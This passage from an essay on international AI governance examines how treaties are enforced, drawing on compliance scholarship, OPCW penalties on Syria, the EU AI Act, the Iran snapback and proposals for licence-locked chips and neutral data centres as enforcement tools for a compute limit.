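All of this assumes that a government decides to cheat. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that most breaches instead come from vague treaty language, from states lacking the means to carry out their promises, and from social or economic changes that nobody foresaw. Such breaches could easily happen under an AI agreement. A government might sign it without employing anyone who could tell how much computing the country's data centres do, or it might honestly believe that further training of an old model doesn't count towards a limit.

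They also think that governments keep treaties largely out of habit. Officials have too little time to reconsider whether breaking each rule would benefit their government, so they follow the rules until someone gives them a strong reason not to. A government has also usually bargained with its own ministries for months before signing, and the text reflects what it wanted. They consider sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and think attention to them distracts from cheaper remedies, such as clearer rules, technical help and transparency. In a related paper they add that a high chance of discovery reduces the benefit a violator can expect, and so deters "regardless of the prospect of sanctions".

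That last claim depends on what the violator wants. A state that secretly builds weapons for a surprise attack loses much of the advantage when inspectors expose them. In the example above, if exposure removed 60 per cent of the gain, the expected gain would fall from 30 to about 14, and even the unlikely penalty, with an expected loss of 18, would deter the state. A trained AI model, however, keeps most of its uses after exposure. It can still write software, analyse intelligence or help to design its successor, although other governments would be on their guard.

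Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states keep treaties in general. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They call the habit of compliance a background assumption, adopted because it is useful for their purpose. They also mention that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population collapsed. A compute limit set too high could also fail, even if monitors had no breaches to report.

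Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this approach the "managerial" school. They accept that states mostly keep their treaties and seldom punish each other, but not that this makes punishment unimportant. They compare states to school orchestras that rehearse less but still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces. If governments likewise avoid signing treaties they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high even without enforcement, and their record will be poor evidence of how well they would comply with a harder treaty.

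In their terms, how hard a treaty is depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. Each country does better in any single period by breaking the agreement, and the temptation to do so grows faster than the agreement's benefits as the agreed cuts get larger. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a violation leads to two periods without cooperation. A treaty that cuts them by about 37 per cent holds only if a violation ends cooperation permanently, and no threat of this kind can support a deeper cut. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but more generally, a violator must stand to lose at least as much from punishment as it would gain by cheating, and that gain is larger in deeper treaties.

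Downs and colleagues surveyed American arms agreements since 1945 and found few deep ones. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides were planning anyway. The clearest exceptions are the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither had provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, since the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This explanation fits START, signed in 1991, better than the intermediate-range treaty, signed in 1987. It is also hard to refute, because nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties.

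Downs and colleagues take their examples of deliberate cheating from the naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington in the 1920s. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons when the limit for such conversions was 33,000. The carriers are a less clear case, because the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection, which is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes have in mind. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan laid it down in 1937, after the treaty had expired. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

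The two schools disagree less about a particular AI agreement than about AI agreements in general. A duty to report safety tests that the leading companies already run would be shallow. Most breaches would probably come from confusion or a lack of trained staff, and a monitor could deal with them by asking questions and offering help. A limit that stopped those companies from training better models would be much deeper, because they and their governments would give up something they badly want. Help from the monitor could still prevent accidental breaches of such a limit, but it would not dissuade a government that had decided a secret training run was worth the risk.

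### How often treaties provide for penalties

If Downs and colleagues are right, states should write punishments into treaties that members are tempted to break. *What's left out and why?* (Koremenos 2013) examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the collection of treaties registered with the UN.

| Subject | Agreements in the sample | Share with a formal punishment |
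|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% |
| All | 234 | 33% |

Agreements were on average about 29 percentage points more likely to include a formal punishment where members had an incentive to defect, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. Monitoring is more common than punishment, appearing in 60 per cent of the sample and 89 per cent of the disarmament agreements, according to *Monitoring provisions*, a chapter of Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016). The book's opening chapter adds that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal part in the monitoring.

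The figure for security agreements probably overstates how many of them can punish anyone reliably. Koremenos counts an agreement as having a formal punishment if it lets members complain to the Security Council, so the Biological Weapons Convention qualifies even though a permanent member can veto any action. The total of 33 per cent does not describe treaties as a whole, because she deliberately sampled the four subjects at different rates. The data also cover only what governments wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

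Koremenos's chapter *Punishment provisions* (2016) asks why so few security agreements provide for punishment when cheating on them can be so dangerous. She argues that governments often expect to punish violators but leave this out of the text. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment, but members know that a violator may lose trade, aid or diplomatic support. To look for other cases, she built a statistical model of which agreements should contain a punishment provision, and used it to identify 13 that lacked one. At the time of writing, she had found some form of enforcement in five of them and one clear failure of cooperation.

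These 13 agreements tended to join countries with different political systems and very unequal military power. Such countries find it hard to agree on penalties in advance, and the strongest of them like to stay free to decide case by case. The statistical comparison is suggestive at most, because it rests on very few agreements, only seven of the 13 in the tests of political systems. Still, an AI agreement that included the United States, China and many smaller states would have a very similar mix of members. Its strongest members would probably prefer unwritten penalties, which keep e uncertain for everyone else. An unwritten penalty may deter a small country that depends on one of these strong members for chips, but it is harder to see who would apply one to the United States or China.

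### Which treaties produce results

Koremenos's data cannot show whether punishments work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to find out in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a statistical analysis. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

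In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. For the other five fields, the research team compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

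The evidence does not support such a firm conclusion. Governments choose which treaties contain penalties, so treaties with penalties may do better because of the kind of government that accepts them. Governments could also add penalties mainly where they expect trouble, which would make penalties look less effective than they are. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance. A small effect in a very large study can have a high Z-statistic, so the analysis does not show how much difference enforcement made in practice. The researchers also left out agreements between two countries, which include most of the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.

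The result for transparency and oversight is the most relevant to a monitor without penalties, and it does not support the hope that exposure alone usually changes what governments do. It also does not show that monitoring is useless, because the analysis was of the link between each feature and a treaty's results, and a monitor may matter mainly by making penalties possible. In the condition for compliance, d and e are multiplied, so the expected loss is zero if a treaty has excellent inspectors but no penalty, or a severe penalty but nobody to detect the breach.

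## Bodies that both investigate and penalise

An agreement can also give both tasks to a single organisation, which then does not have to wait for the Security Council to act on its findings. The OPCW has done both in one case. In 2018 its members told its staff to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 the members themselves voted to penalise Syria. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has much stronger powers, but over companies. It can demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine the companies.

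### What OPCW members can decide themselves

Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference of the States Parties does not need approval from the United Nations to suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures. Only suspension requires that the state has first missed a deadline set by the Executive Council.

Only the UN can impose stronger measures. If a case is both grave and urgent, the Executive Council can take it to the UN without waiting for the Conference to meet.

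The Chemical Weapons Convention's paragraph on suspension includes the words "inter alia", so the Conference can probably choose measures that the text does not name. It cannot expel a state, because Article VIII protects every state's membership. This rule makes sense because an expelled state would no longer have to admit inspectors or destroy its weapons.

If members cannot reach consensus, the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count, which has made a large difference in the votes on Syria.

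| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2018 | Have the staff identify attackers | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| 21 April 2021 | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 |
| 30 November 2023 | Recommend limits on chemical transfers to Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 |

In 2023 only 56 per cent of the states that took part voted in favour. If abstentions had counted, all three proposals would have failed.

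### The attribution team

After Russia's vetoes ended the joint UN-OPCW investigation in November 2017, no international inspectors had a mandate to say who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Britain proposed that the OPCW take over the task, partly because it blamed Russia for poisoning a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

The Conference met in special session that June. Members defeated five amendments to the British draft before adopting it, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Russia, Iran and Syria opposed it. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and after the vote its envoy questioned the OPCW's future, as Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported.

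The OPCW's Conference based its 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, mainly on its general powers under Article VIII to review compliance and decide any matter related to the treaty. The decision allowed the staff to name the perpetrators in Syria where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used and the joint investigation had not already reported. Outside Syria, the Director-General can provide experts to help identify an attacker only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for them.

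The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, covering three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Conference later described these attacks in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian Su-22 aircraft from the Shayrat airbase dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, affecting at least 16 and 60 people respectively, and that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital on 25 March, affecting at least 30. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In later reports the team blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma,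 and Islamic State for a mustard attack on Marea.

Syria refused to cooperate with the team or give it access, although the Security Council had ordered it in 2013 to cooperate with the OPCW. This fits the argument that a state will obstruct inspectors whose findings may lead to punishment. But Syria had also withheld information from the staff checking its weapons declaration, who had no mandate to name attackers. It is therefore hard to say how much access the OPCW lost because of the new task.

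The team does not propose penalties. It reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and governments decide what to do next. The OPCW thus handles both investigation and penalties, but gives them to different people.

### What Syria lost

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah
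- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had
- resolve the open questions about its original declaration

The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of them. On 21 April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's rights by the required two-thirds majority, as DW reported. France led the proposal. This was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights since its founding in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The suspension came four years after the attacks, but only about a year after the team's first report.

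Syria could no longer vote in the OPCW, run for a seat on the Executive Council or hold any of the organisation's offices. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that it could still attend meetings and submit documents. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) called the motion "largely symbolic". Syria had one vote among 193 members and was already losing votes by wide margins, so the suspension could not have changed many results.

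The 2023 recommendation could have had a greater effect on Syria. In *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023), the OPCW's Conference declared that Syria had seriously damaged the purpose of the treaty. It then recommended that members limit sales to Syria and asked them to help with criminal investigations of the attacks. It took the list of goods to block from the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea. Every UN member has to apply that list to North Korea because the Security Council adopted the sanctions, but each government could choose whether to apply it to Syria.

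Forty-five states abstained on the measure, including Brazil, Algeria and Bangladesh, and ten voted against it, including China, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2023). At the Security Council, the United Arab Emirates warned that limits on chemicals with peaceful uses would worsen the humanitarian situation in Syria, according to United Nations coverage of the meeting. The United States and the European Union already had their own sanctions on Syria, so it is hard to isolate any effect of the OPCW's recommendation.

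The Conference also sent the case to the UN, where Russia and China could veto any sanctions. Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* predicted in 2021 that a referral would probably achieve nothing because of this veto power. More than two and a half years after the suspension, the Director-General reported that Syria had still not completed any of the three tasks.

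### Syria after Assad

Syria's conduct changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government recognised all the OPCW's mandates, including the attribution team's. From March 2025, inspectors visited declared and suspected sites and interviewed former weapons experts. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By then OPCW staff had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared (OPCW, 2026). They suspected that Assad's government had not declared about 100 other sites.

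The 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights only after it had finished all three tasks. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition by letting the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". It added in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors, although Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration remained open. Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "change in circumstances".

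Syria began to cooperate because its government fell, and there is no sign that losing its voting rights contributed to the fall. The suspension may have been more useful afterwards, because it gave the OPCW something to offer the new government. The Council approved the first plans for destroying and monitoring the newly declared weapons on the day it restored Syria's rights. Its members had based their decision about how strictly to apply a rule on their judgement of the government then in power, as the IAEA Board had done with Romania.

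### What the penalties cost the OPCW

The OPCW had usually taken decisions by consensus. In November 2018 Russia and its allies challenged the budget, which included money for the new team, and members had to vote on it for the first time, according to Reuters (2018). They approved it, and on the same day rejected a Russian-backed proposal by 82 votes to 30. Members now vote on the most divisive questions, though they still decide some matters by consensus, as they did when they restored Syria's rights.

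Russia has also lost its seat on the 41-member Executive Council. In 2023 it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It failed again in each of the next three years and got 46 votes on 24 November 2026, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably hurt it more in these elections than its objections to the attribution team.

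Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* that countries with the same military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council's seats. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for a substantive decision, so if Tarabrin is right, these countries could block a decision together but would still need other votes to pass one.

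The OPCW is also short of money. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) reported that the OPCW would freeze part of its work from 1 December 2026 because members had not paid their dues. States pay late for many reasons, and the report does not connect the debts with Syria. But a body whose members can withhold money risks losing funding when it penalises one of them.

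None of this has driven Russia out of the OPCW, despite its envoy's warning in 2018. An OPCW investigation into who has used toxic chemicals in Ukraine may be a harder test. Britain asked members to support one in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026. In a national report, Ukraine had accused Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, so the staff could name it as the attacker and two-thirds of the voting members could later suspend its rights. In the Security Council, Russia could veto either step.

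### The European Commission and AI developers

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in the imagined agreement discussed earlier.

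An investigation can begin with a warning from a panel of independent scientists or a complaint from a company that builds on the model. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents. If these do not settle whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or source code. If the tests raise a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall the model.

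The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies if a company refuses access or gives false information, so it cannot avoid a fine by keeping the investigators out. A large developer might still accept a 3 per cent fine to release a very profitable model. It would find an order to take the model off the European market harder to accept, because the loss would last as long as the order.

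### Why the Commission can do both

The European Commission must show a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it imposes a fine. The company can then go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in Italy, in a case brought by the drug company Menarini. The court held that an authority could both investigate and fine a company if a court could fully review the decision.

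Courts can overturn the European Commission's fines. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. A court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was flawed, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2024. A company that thinks the investigators are biased can therefore challenge their decision in court, but a final ruling may take fifteen years. The courts can also suspend an order while they consider a case, which would help a developer that wanted to keep selling a disputed model.

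EU law also gives the Commission a way to collect its fines. National authorities must enforce them against companies as they would a domestic judgment, without another vote by governments. The EU treaty excludes states from this rule. When the Commission thinks a member state has broken EU law, it has to ask the Court of Justice to impose a penalty. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to comply with an earlier judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to the country. This worked because Hungary receives a lot of EU funding.

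A company is also easier to penalise because it usually wants to keep selling in Europe and cannot veto the decision. But its home government may defend it. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined the social media company X €120 million under another law, the Digital Services Act. American officials denounced the fine as an attack on a US company. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission imposed the fine despite the risk of such reactions, but fear of them could make it slower to open the next case.

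The Commission has so far relied heavily on cooperation from AI companies. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission's powers to fine these companies are only a few months old, and the case against X suggests that a contested investigation could take years, during which a developer could release several new models.

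### Which of these conditions a global AI body would have

The founders of a global AI body could copy the OPCW's powers without much difficulty. The new body's staff could name the company or government behind an undeclared training run, and two-thirds of its members could vote to suspend a state's rights, with no state holding a veto. Suspension would matter more than it did for Syria if membership brought something valuable, such as access to advanced chips. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body in which other members could outvote them.

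They would also have to agree on a court. Neither country accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The agreement could instead set up a tribunal where developers could challenge accusations or fines. Governments might find that easier to accept because they would not be the defendants, but they would still have to let foreign judges see evidence about some of their most valuable companies.

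A global body would have no police or market of its own, so each member government would need to pass a law making the body's fines enforceable in its national courts. This could work against a company that had hidden a training run from its own government. If the company refused to pay in one country, courts in other countries could seize its assets there. But a powerful government could still repeal its law or tell its officials not to cooperate.

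Military programmes would be the hardest to cover. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even though EU members share courts and a budget. Rival powers would be at least as reluctant to open such work to a common investigator. If one of their governments ordered a secret training run, fining the company that carried it out would do little, because the government could reimburse the company.

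## Penalties that take effect without a new vote

Governments can agree on a penalty before anyone has broken the rules and let it take effect unless they vote to stop it. If that vote is held in the Security Council, the Council has to pass a resolution to stop the penalty. A veto, which would normally protect the accused state, then blocks that resolution and lets the penalty take effect.

### The snapback in Resolution 2231

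In July 2015 the Council unanimously endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The text of Resolution 2231, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), ended the earlier UN sanctions once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. It also contained a procedure for bringing them back, known as the snapback:

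1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the notifying state reports within the 30 days that the issue is resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.
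4. If the Council has not adopted the resolution when the 30 days end, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal before the Council | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| A permanent member votes against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Seven of the 15 members abstain | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

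The notifying state needs no finding from the IAEA. The agency's report lifted the sanctions automatically in January 2016, but only a government could start the process of restoring them.

Russia and China gave up their usual veto when they voted for this resolution. In return, the sanctions on Iran ended, and the resolution was to expire after ten years unless a state had used the snapback. Russia's ambassador told the Council that the deal contained "reliable filters to resolve all disagreements". The resolution also declares that the deal sets no precedent for other states. It also helped negotiators that the penalties already existed in resolutions that Russia and China had supported. The parties to an AI agreement would have to write theirs from scratch.

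### The return of sanctions in 2025

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change this. Most Council members disagreed, and the Council's president refused to act on the notification. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but hardly any other government applied them.

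France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 (United Nations, 2025). They could not have waited much longer, because the process takes 30 days and the resolution was due to expire on 18 October.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the draft to keep the sanctions lifted (AP, 2025). On 19 September only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, while nine members voted against and two abstained (Rudaw, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

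The draft of 19 September was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. The reversed default still mattered, because if the nine governments that opposed the draft had instead been voting for new sanctions, they would have had exactly the number of votes they needed, and Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

The sanctions returned on 27 September, three and a half months after the IAEA Board's finding against Iran and almost a year before the Board made its own referral.

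### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Russia and China deny that the snapback took place. They consider the sanctions permanently lifted since 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that Russia's representative told the Council in March 2026 that the three European governments and the United States had lost the right to use the procedure by violating the deal themselves. France replied that it had never violated the deal.

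A narrower objection concerns the order of the steps. According to Iran International, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the Europeans of having "grossly violated" the deal's procedure for disputes. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) likewise treats a complaint under that procedure as the necessary first step. The Europeans answered that they had begun the procedure in January 2020. The resolution's wording favours them, since it only "encourages" the parties to use the procedure and makes the snapback depend on what the notifying state believes. But the resolution gave nobody the power to settle such a dispute. The Council was to consider any opinion from the deal's Advisory Board, but it would not have been binding.

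Russia and China could not stop the sanctions, but they have obstructed the bodies meant to oversee them. The snapback revived a Security Council committee on Iran and authorised a panel of experts. The committee still had no chair in September 2026 and could not work, and the two governments had rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April, as Massoud reported. The panel still had no members when Russia and China vetoed its renewal that September, which ended its authority.

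France has raised the possibility of a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that now covers North Korea, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Washington would form a panel and invite other countries, but did not explain how it would work (JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*).

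It is therefore hard to tell how far states apply the sanctions. The European Union restored its matching measures on 29 September 2025, and Turkey froze the assets of Iranian people and organisations soon afterwards. In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, Britain's ambassador, MacIntosh, insisted that the sanctions bind every UN member. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Waltz told the General Assembly Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If true, Russia broke the restored arms embargo within weeks or months, but the claim comes from an opponent, and the panel that should have checked it did not exist. It is also unclear how much the snapback added to the pressure on Iran, because the United States already had extensive sanctions of its own.

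The snapback gave willing governments a legal basis for sanctions that Russia and China would otherwise have vetoed, but it could not make other governments apply them.

### Reports at the World Trade Organization

Under the international trade rules before 1995, a ruling by a panel of experts became binding only if every government accepted it, including the one that had lost. Since then, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have adopted a panel's report unless all of them agree to reject it, and the winner has no reason to agree. If the loser still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Members also grant that request unless all of them agree to reject it, although the loser can have arbitrators review the amount of retaliation.

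Appeals were the system's weak point. A government that loses a case can appeal to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. Member governments appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their authority and blocked every appointment from 2017 on. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a new case.

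Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now stall a ruling indefinitely by appealing to an appeals court that has no judges. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after the EU won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and other members have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

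Russia and China could block a chair and a panel without changing the snapback rule, and the United States likewise did not have to change the rule on adopting reports. A government could obstruct an automatic penalty in an AI agreement in the same way if members had to agree on each new judge, inspector or budget. To prevent this, the agreement could, for example, let officials stay in office until members choose a successor and carry over last year's budget until they approve a new one.

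### Goldschmidt's proposal

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, wants the Security Council to fix the consequences of nuclear non-compliance before a case arises. In essays for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he proposed a binding resolution under Chapter VII that names no country. In outline, a state that the IAEA found in non-compliance would have to give inspectors more access than its safeguards agreement allows, until they had resolved the problem. If it did not cooperate, it would have to suspend sensitive work such as uranium enrichment. If it then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did, its existing nuclear material and equipment would stay under safeguards.

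Goldschmidt argues that governments can agree on such rules more easily before they know whose friend will be accused. The Security Council's 2013 resolution on Syria also promised measures in advance but did not name them, so Russia could still veto each one.

The order of his penalties also makes sense, because more access burdens an innocent state relatively little and gives inspectors a chance to discover that they were wrong. But the IAEA Board would still make the finding, and its members might hesitate even more to declare a breach if they knew that penalties would follow.

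The Council has not adopted the proposal. Its permanent members would risk little by doing so, since they do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. A similar resolution on AI would expose the United States and China to penalties, so they are much less likely to consent to it.

### Chips that need a licence to run

All these penalties come after the breach, and governments have to carry them out. Some proposals for AI would build the penalty into the hardware instead. Harack and colleagues describe chips that run at full capacity only while they hold a valid licence, which is a signed and encrypted message that expires after a set time. A developer would have to get the licence before a training run, so refusing it would prevent the run.

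The issuer could stop a developer from collecting licences in advance by sending each chip a new puzzle at every renewal. The chip can solve the puzzle only with a secret key stored inside it. A late renewal request could lead to an inspection, because someone might have tampered with the chip in the meantime.

Much depends on who issues the licences.

| Issuer | If the inspected state leaves the agreement | Main drawback |
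|---|---|---|
| The inspected state, with the verifier watching | It keeps using its chips | Leaving costs it little |
| The verifier | Its chips lose capacity when their licences expire, unless it can break the locks | A foreign body or rival can disable its data centres |
| Several parties together | The same, unless enough of them keep issuing licences | Each party may gain a veto, and every place that stores a key is a target |

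Shared licences would use cryptography to split the power to sign among several parties. If five parties hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, and so can anyone who destroys a key. If three signatures are enough, at least three parties must refuse to stop the chips. An inspected state that holds one key and has two loyal allies among the other holders could then renew its own licences whatever the monitor finds. Negotiators would have to argue about how many signatures to require, much as the UN's founders argued about the veto.

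The United States and China might also hold each other's licences. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts vulnerability to the other. In a more speculative version, each could limit the other's chips to a set percentage of their capacity, and so respond to a small violation with a small cut in capacity.

Another method is to have the hardware encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from the developer's side and one from the verifier. The verifier would release its key only after checking the model. If the two sides never resolved a dispute, the developer could not use the model and would have to pay for the training again.

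Part of this technology exists. Intel has sold processors with functions that customers unlock by licence, and recent Nvidia chips can run calculations on data that the machine's owner cannot read. But Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a government holding the chips could attempt. Adding locks to chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and developers would have to replace their old ones. Governments also could not confirm that the locks had no other functions, since no known method can fully examine a leading chip without destroying it. Locks around a whole rack of chips would be easier for both sides to inspect, but simple ones might be easier to remove.

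### Data centres that a state would forfeit

States could also place some of their chips in a data centre in a third country. A neutral government or international body would run the data centre, and both the inspected state and the verifier would monitor it. A state that left the agreement would lose the use of those chips without any vote on a penalty. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move computing there gradually and in equal steps, so that neither has to trust the other with much at the start.

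Suppose a country has $100 billion worth of chips and keeps $40 billion worth in a neutral country. If it expects to gain $30 billion by leaving, it will stay. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. If these lost 30 per cent a year, they would be worth $28 billion after one year, and the country would gain more by leaving than it would lose. The states would have to keep adding new chips to maintain the deterrent.

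The host could seize the building, or a great power could pressure the host. Spreading the chips across several countries would limit what any one host could demand. To protect secrets, both sides might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data.

In 2025 these neutral data centres were still a proposal. Harack and colleagues thought construction could start at once on a smaller type, used only for checking models, but they knew of no public solution to some of its security problems.

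### Who pulls the trigger

Under the snapback, sanctions stay lifted until a government accuses Iran and accepts the political consequences, whereas licensed chips slow down unless the issuer renews the licence. A verifier that issues licences could delay a renewal to win an unrelated trade dispute and blame a technical problem. An agreement could prevent some of this by requiring the issuer to renew every licence unless it names a specific breach, and by letting a tribunal order the renewal within days.

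Governments may also dispute whether the one filing a notification still has the right to do so. The 2020 and 2025 disputes over restoring UN sanctions on Iran were both partly about this. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by stating who may start the process, whether they keep that right if they leave or break the rules themselves, and who settles disagreements about it.

### False alarms

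A mistaken accusation does more damage when penalties are automatic, because nobody has to be persuaded before the penalty follows. A News reported that the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states in a single year. If a monitor covering that many states wrongly accused 1 per cent of complying states, nearly two innocent countries a year would face penalties.

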